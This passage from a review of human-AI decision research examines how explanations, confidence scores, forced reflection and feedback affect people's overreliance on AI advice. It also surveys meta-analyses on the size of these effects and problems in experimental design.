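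- Without an explanation, checking costs effort worth 5 cents, so the participant accepts the advice.
- With a simple explanation, checking costs 1 cent, so the participant checks.
- With a complicated explanation, checking costs 4 cents, so the participant accepts the advice.

If a right answer paid 20 cents, checking would gain 6 cents and the participant would check in all three cases.

Vasconcelos and co-authors (2023) tested this reasoning in five experiments, in which people looked for the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation was easy to follow. The reward for a right answer also affected overreliance. Raees and Papangelis likewise describe people as weighing the value of a correct answer against the effort of reaching it.

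A maze is an ideal case because an explanation can prove the answer. If it draws a route to the exit, anyone can check that the line crosses no walls. An attribution does not prove a prediction in this way. A loan officer who sees Shapley values of (1, 1) can check that they add up to the applicant's score of 2, but not whether the applicant would repay.

If the explanation also lists the inputs, the officer can still compare them with the applicant's documents. So if the proposal is right, attributions will help people catch errors in a record more than errors in the model's judgment.

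It also explains much of what Bansal and colleagues found. People can quickly tell whether a short review is positive by reading it, so highlighting words saves little effort. Highlighting may even discourage checking, because someone who sees a highlighted positive sentence at the start may stop before reaching a negative ending. The LSAT arguments were harder to check, because the reader had to judge whether each one was sound, and the researcher had written a supporting argument for every option. It is similarly hard to check a fluent argument that a language model has written for a wrong answer.

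The proposal fits the apartment experiments less well. The weights made the bathroom mistake easy to check, but people missed it until something drew their attention to the layout. The clinicians also had evidence that the biased models were unreliable. Making an answer easy to check is therefore not enough, because people also have to notice that something needs checking.

The confidence scores that Zhang and colleagues tested calibrated people's trust without giving them any way to check the prediction. A good score can help people choose which cases to check, and a good explanation can then make checking easier, so the two could work well together.

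### Making people think first

Another approach is to make people think about the case before they accept the advice. Buçinca and co-authors (2021) tested three ways of doing this, described in *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023): people had to answer before seeing the advice, ask for it if they wanted it, or wait for it to appear. These methods reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. The study compared ways of presenting advice, so it is evidence for forced reflection rather than for explanations by themselves. People also tended to dislike the methods that worked best, which gives companies a reason to avoid them.

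Spillner and colleagues found the opposite when they tested one of these methods. Their participants imagined working in a university's support office and predicted whether 15 students would graduate or drop out. The records were real, but the researchers set the simulated AI to be wrong about four students. Half the participants saw its advice immediately, and the other half had to make their own prediction first. Within each half, some also saw the three features that best supported the AI's answer.

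Answering first increased the odds that someone would end up agreeing with wrong advice by about 58%. Explanations had no significant effect on those odds. They slightly increased stated trust among people who had answered first and slightly decreased it among those who had not.

Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already worked on a case were more open to advice about it. Paying participants £3 however well they did may also have affected the results. The explanations could not reveal a mistake, since they listed only features that supported the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Forced reflection may work better when the explanations give people useful information.

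The result also poses a problem for research methods, since most recent studies use the two-step design. If answering first changes how much people rely on the advice, a company can't assume that the rate of reliance measured in these studies will apply to a product that shows advice immediately.

Thinking for oneself can also lead to underreliance, the rejection of correct advice. In a study by He and colleagues, 249 people answered logic questions, and those who overestimated their own ability relied too little on the AI. Explanations based on the logical structure of the text did not help. A tutorial that showed people their mistakes helped them judge their ability more accurately, and the overconfident then relied on the AI more appropriately. But people who had underestimated their ability relied on it less appropriately after the tutorial. People's trust in a model depends partly on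 their confidence in their own ability, and explaining the model does little to correct that confidence.

### Loans, hiring and skin lesions

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed two experiments in which a total of 242 people used AI advice to approve loans or select job applicants. They compared explanations of individual predictions with more general descriptions of how the model behaved. They estimated from a statistical model that, when the AI was right but its confidence was low, people decided correctly about 59% of the time with an individual explanation and 49% with a general one. When the AI was right and its confidence was high, the figures were about 81% and 73%.

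These gains don't show better calibration, because they come only from cases in which the AI was right, where following it more often would also have improved accuracy. The cases in which the AI was wrong matter more, but the analysis of those used just 133 decisions, all with low confidence. Individual explanations seemed to reduce overreliance among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking and to increase it among those who do.

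That pattern was barely significant (p = 0.041), and the published figures are inconsistent. In the text, overreliance in the first group fell from about 28% to 11%, but the regression table implies a fall from 81% to 62% in the hiring task. Neither comparison included people who saw no explanation. This evidence does not yet justify giving different explanations to people with different personalities. The original loan experiment had a simpler result worth following up. Counterfactuals improved accuracy when the AI was right and reduced mental effort, even though people rated them as harder to understand.

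Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, studied what people should learn about an AI before they use it. In a preregistered experiment, 418 people in the UK judged predictions about 15 images of skin lesions. Everyone saw a melanoma score, a reliability score and a saliency map made with Integrated Gradients, so the experiment can't show whether the map helped.

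Some people were introduced to the system with examples of confident predictions, uncertain ones or both. One group also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction. Only this disclosure of limitations reliably affected calibration compared with giving no examples, and it did so only for ratings of individual predictions, in about half of the analyses. It had no reliable effect on trust in the system as a whole.

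Participants did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, unsurprisingly, since they did not learn which predictions were right. Their ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were strongly correlated (0.87 or more), so asking several questions about trust may add little information.

Ventura and colleagues emphasise that the set of cases people saw had much more influence than the introduction. On average, the set explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated people's case ratings were. But much of this could arise even if nobody noticed any difference between the sets. If everyone reported 70% trust, people whose set contained 70% right predictions would look perfectly calibrated, and those whose set contained 50% would be off by 20 points. Differences in the ratings themselves are better evidence that the set influenced people, and the set explained only 6% of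 the variation in those ratings.

### Online participants, frequent errors and short sessions

Most of these experiments used people with no professional stake in the task. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies relied on novices and 7 simulated the AI. Zhang and colleagues paid 5 cents for a right answer and took away 2 cents for a wrong one. These payments encourage some effort, but a loan officer who could lose a job over a bad loan might check more carefully, or less carefully under time pressure. The clinicians' results suggest that professional knowledge alone doesn't protect people from bad advice, but the clinicians were also responding to written cases, with no patient at risk.

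*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an experiment in which physicians interview virtual patients by voice, with or without live AI suggestions. The researchers record how often a physician's diagnosis matches a wrong suggestion that was visible at the time. This measures overreliance in a realistic conversation, but the experiment compares AI help with no help. To isolate the effect of explanations, researchers would need to give both groups the same suggestions and show the reasons to only one group.

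Researchers also show people wrong predictions much more often than they would occur in practice, because they need enough of them to study. The loan model that Cau and Spano used was 83% accurate on test data, but half of the predictions they showed people were wrong. Zhang and colleagues included extra low-confidence cases, which reduced their model's accuracy from 84% to 75%.

As the loan officer example showed, the model's error rate can determine whether explanations appear to improve decisions. Researchers should therefore report separately how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice, so that a bank can recalculate the result for its own model's error rate. Even then, people may behave differently when errors are rare. They may stop checking for wrong predictions if they see one a month instead of one every few minutes.

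The sessions were also short, lasting 13 to 16 minutes on average in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, about half an hour in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, and 34 minutes in the skin-lesion study. People may need longer to learn where a model fails, or they may pay less attention to explanations once they are used to them.

A bank could run a longer test by choosing at random which loan officers see explanations and then following the loans. It would learn which borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. To judge those refusals, it would also have to approve a random sample of the applicants its officers wanted to reject and accept the losses from those loans.

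## Meta-analyses of the user experiments

Some user experiments found that explanations improved people's decisions, many found no clear effect, and a few found that explanations made decisions worse. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, giving more weight to more precise results. It also measures how much more the results differ than they would by chance.

### Effect sizes and comparisons

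Experiments use different tasks and scales, so researchers first convert each result to a standardised effect size. They divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores vary. Most of the analyses below use Hedges' g, a version that corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) was the first meta-analysis of this question. In one of the experiments it pooled, people predicted incomes from census data. They were right 73% of the time with explained advice and 70% with unexplained advice. The standard deviation was about 10.6 percentage points, so the effect size was 3/10.6, or 0.28.

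The size of an effect also depends on what the researchers compare explained advice with. Suppose people judge loan applications correctly 70% of the time alone, 76% with a model's advice, and 77% with explained advice, while the model alone is right 80% of the time. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the same experiment gives three effect sizes:

| Explained advice compared with | Difference | Effect size |
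|---|---|---|
| No advice | +7 points | 0.7 |
| The same advice without explanations | +1 point | 0.1 |
| The better of person and model | −3 points | −0.3 |

Only the second comparison isolates the effect of the explanation. The first also includes the benefit of the advice, and the third is about whether the bank should combine people and the model at all.

### Explained and unexplained advice

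Schemmer and colleagues found nine suitable articles. Explained advice improved accuracy by 0.59 compared with no advice (95% interval 0.39 to 0.79), but by only 0.07 compared with unexplained advice (−0.15 to 0.30). The second estimate came from 11 comparisons, including two that tested confidence scores, which the researchers counted as explanations. They calculated that the true effect in a new experiment could plausibly lie between −0.59 and 0.74.

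Later meta-analyses estimated the average more precisely but did not change it much. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) pooled 14 articles and estimated the gain over unexplained advice at 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.18). *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) expanded this to 27 articles reporting 33 studies. All the studies measured the share of yes-or-no decisions that people got right, and gave each participant only one kind of support.

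| | Against no advice | Against unexplained advice |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4,589 | 7,706 |
| Effect size (95% interval) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Studies at low risk of bias | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Studies with some concerns | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Studies at high risk of bias | none | 0.28 |

If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 means about nine more correct decisions per thousand. Leaving out any single study hardly changed the estimate of 0.09.

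Haag rated the risk of bias with a standard checklist for randomised trials. Common problems were failing to describe how people were assigned to groups and excluding more than a tenth of participants from the analysis. Seventeen studies had a low risk, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk. Without those four, the gain over unexplained advice fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant (−0.01 to 0.15).

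The link between bias and larger effects is plausible but uncertain. It depends heavily on four studies, and it did not appear in the comparison with no advice, where the low-risk studies reported the larger gains. The figures for the middle group are also inconsistent, since Haag calls the effect significant (p = 0.02) but gives an interval that includes zero (−0.04 to 0.25). Whether or not the link is real, the average gain from explanations is small.

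Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation. Compared with advice given without an explanation, the effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Two years earlier, with fewer studies, Haag had estimated 0.06 for attributions, 0.18 for examples and 0.17 for counterfactuals, so attributions moved from last to first. We would expect such a reversal if the rankings were mostly noise.

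This doesn't prove that the types work equally well. The interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, and that category also includes Anchors, which does not show how to change a prediction. Counterfactuals might also be more useful to a rejected applicant than to someone judging whether a prediction is right, and these experiments tested only the second use.

### The better of person and machine

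*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did better than people alone, with an effect of 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, with an effect of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07).

People working with an AI did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one paper, where the AI was 73% accurate on both. When classifying bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. When detecting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following it. Vaccaro and colleagues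 suggest that people who know a task well are also better at judging when to trust the AI's advice.

Neither explanations of the AI's advice nor confidence scores made a significant difference to either comparison. This analysis is a weaker test of explanations than Haag's because it also compares conditions from different experiments, which differ in many ways besides the explanations. But both analyses found that explanations add little on average. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to dividing the work between people and AI.

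An update limited to generative AI complicates this advice. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find the studies and extract the data, and did small checks themselves. Across 420 papers, people working with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35). This time, the gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002).

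Vaccaro and colleagues call this result exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they tested. They report it only for the comparison with people alone, where explanations could raise accuracy just by leading people to follow a more accurate AI. Explanations from generative AI are probably mostly written text, so the result may not apply to LIME or SHAP.

### Feedback on earlier decisions

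People can learn when to trust a model only if they find out when it was wrong. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) checks which of the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis reported experiments that gave participants the right answer as they worked. Only 10 did, and the answer nearly always came after every case. The typical experiment lasted one session of about 30 cases.

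Berger and colleagues then compared the performance of people working with an AI to that of the better of the two alone. When people got explanations without feedback, the effect was −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11). When they got both, it was 0.30, but the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). There was strong evidence that feedback made a difference in studies with explanations, but no such evidence in studies without them. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations are useful for this purpose only when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

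That hypothesis is reasonable, but the data can't establish it because none of the pooled studies varied feedback at random. Studies that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways that affected the result. For example, three of the seven tasks that Berger and colleagues list as having both feedback and explanations come from Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Bansal and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good, which gives people working with the model a better chance of outperforming either alone. They did so on the beer reviews, but with or without explanations, so explanations can't account for that success.

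A proper test would randomly assign people to receive explanations, feedback, both or neither. If Berger and colleagues are right, explanations should help more when people also receive feedback. Even if they do, the result might not apply to banks, where loan officers wait months or years to learn whether a borrower repays.

### Accuracy, reliance and trust

Haag's analysis measures accuracy, which can change even when people get no better or worse at telling right advice from wrong. For example, if explanations make people accept both right and wrong yes-or-no advice 10 percentage points more often, their accuracy rises by 8 points when the model is right 90% of the time, but not at all when it is right half the time.

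A small average gain in accuracy could therefore come from greater compliance, better judgment or both. Haag acknowledges that the analysis does not cover trust calibration. Haag also could not test whether the model's accuracy influenced the results, because too few studies reported the necessary data or the studies differed too little.

Reliance is difficult to pool directly because researchers define it differently. Suppose a loan officer's first answer is wrong, the model gives the same wrong answer, and the officer keeps it. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, ten of the 22 studies used a definition that counts this as overreliance. Another ten used one that excludes it because the advice did not change the officer's mind. Researchers could therefore observe identical behaviour in two experiments and report different rates of overreliance. If they published every first answer, piece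 of advice and final answer, anyone could apply a single definition to all the data.

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found what they call a moderate positive correlation between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it. They conclude that explainability helps build trust but is not the main factor. The correlation does not show whether people followed the AI more often or whether the AI deserved the extra trust.

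### Selective publication and unclear tasks

A pooled average can mislead if disappointing experiments remain unpublished. The usual check is whether small experiments report larger effects than big ones, since a small experiment with a weak result is the easiest to abandon. Haag found no sign of this in either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues found it in both 2024 and 2026 for the gain over people alone, but not for the comparison with the better of person and AI. They suggest that researchers and journals have mostly been interested in whether AI helps people, so selection would affect results on that question. The check can't detect results that are missing for reasons unrelated to an experiment's size.

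Meta-analyses can also lose studies because of poor reporting. Haag excluded eight articles after requesting their standard deviations and getting no reply. The analyses also share studies. Bansal and colleagues' experiment appears in those by Schemmer, Haag and Berger, so agreement among these three is not independent confirmation. The 2026 analysis of generative AI is the exception, since almost all its studies are new.

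Averages also don't show how much results differ between tasks. Chance would not explain about 86% of the variation in Haag's comparison with no advice, or about 50% in the comparison with unexplained advice. In the second comparison, removing five unusual results out of 68 reduced this share to 15% and left the average at 0.10. Most experiments therefore seem to show a small gain, but a bank can't tell from the average whether its own task would be an exception.

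Pooling results also can't correct an experiment in which participants had no clear task. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call a decision biased only if a perfectly rational participant could have worked out the best choice from the information provided. Of the 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions they examined, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, and only 10 of those 39 met this standard in at least one version of the experiment.

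Their example is an imagined study in which people decide whether to book flights, using a model that predicts delays with 80% accuracy. Participants lose 50 cents each time they book a flight that is delayed or turn down one that is on time. Those who see explanations follow wrong predictions more often, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause overreliance. But nobody told the participants how often flights are delayed, or exactly what the model's confidence score meant.

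Whether participants should follow the model depends on the missing delay rate. Suppose the model is right about 80% of both delayed and punctual flights. If 50 of 1,000 flights are delayed, it predicts 230 delays, of which only 40 occur, so the best choice is to book even when it predicts a delay. If half of all flights are delayed, 80% of its predicted delays occur, and the best choice is to follow it. Participants who did so would accept all its wrong predictions, and the researchers would record this as overreliance, even though no participant could have done better with the prediction alone.

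This criticism weakens claims about human bias more than it weakens Haag's averages. If researchers assigned participants at random, the difference in accuracy between those who saw explanations and those who didn't is still a fair estimate of the explanations' effect in that experiment. But participants who have to guess the delay rate or the scoring rule will make different guesses from one another, which makes their scores vary more and can shrink the standardised effect. Hullman and colleagues recommend telling participants how they will be scored, giving them enough information to estimate the probabilities, and comparing their results with the best achievable score.
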